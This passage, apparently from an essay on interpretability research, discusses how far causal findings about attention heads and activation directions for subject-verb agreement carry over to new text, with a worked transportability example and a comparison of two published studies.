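- check whether the evidence identifies it, or whether several explanations remain that the experiment cannot tell apart
- state the assumptions under which the result would carry over to other inputs, which statisticians call transportability

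A simple case shows how the last of these works. Suppose that a head's effect depends only on whether the subject is next to the verb. The average effect on new text is then

effect on new text = Σ (effect on one kind of sentence) × (share of that kind in the new text)

If the effect is 0.05 when the subject is next to the verb and 0.60 when other words intervene, a test set with equal numbers of both gives an average of 0.325. In text where 90% of subjects are next to their verbs, the average falls to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.105, although the head works as before. The calculation fails if the new text contains a third kind of sentence in which the head behaves differently, a possibility that worries Wu, Tonin and Cevher.

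#### A test on two directions

Comparing Ferrando and Costa-jussà's number direction with Kumon and Yanaka's DAS directions gives a rough test of the argument. Both teams changed activations and measured the average effect on the output, so their evidence is on the same rung of the ladder. But the number direction worked in another language, while the DAS directions failed on new English sentences, so the rung cannot have determined which result would generalise.

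Poor identifiability is a better explanation. Many directions may have fitted Kumon and Yanaka's training sentences about equally well, and training may have settled on one that depended on particular words or templates. Ferrando and Costa-jussà had fewer directions to choose from because they took the main direction of variation in the output of a single head that patching had already shown to affect the verb. The two studies also differ in model and grammatical construction, so this comparison cannot prove the explanation.

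This explanation also came after the fact. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their framework's predictions in advance, and they leave open whether such criteria can predict where an edit to a model will work. Researchers who study agreement could already record their predictions before running a test. For example, if a head carries the subject's number past other words, patching it should change the verb after "The keys to the cabinet" and after "The keys that the man holds", but have little effect after "The keys".
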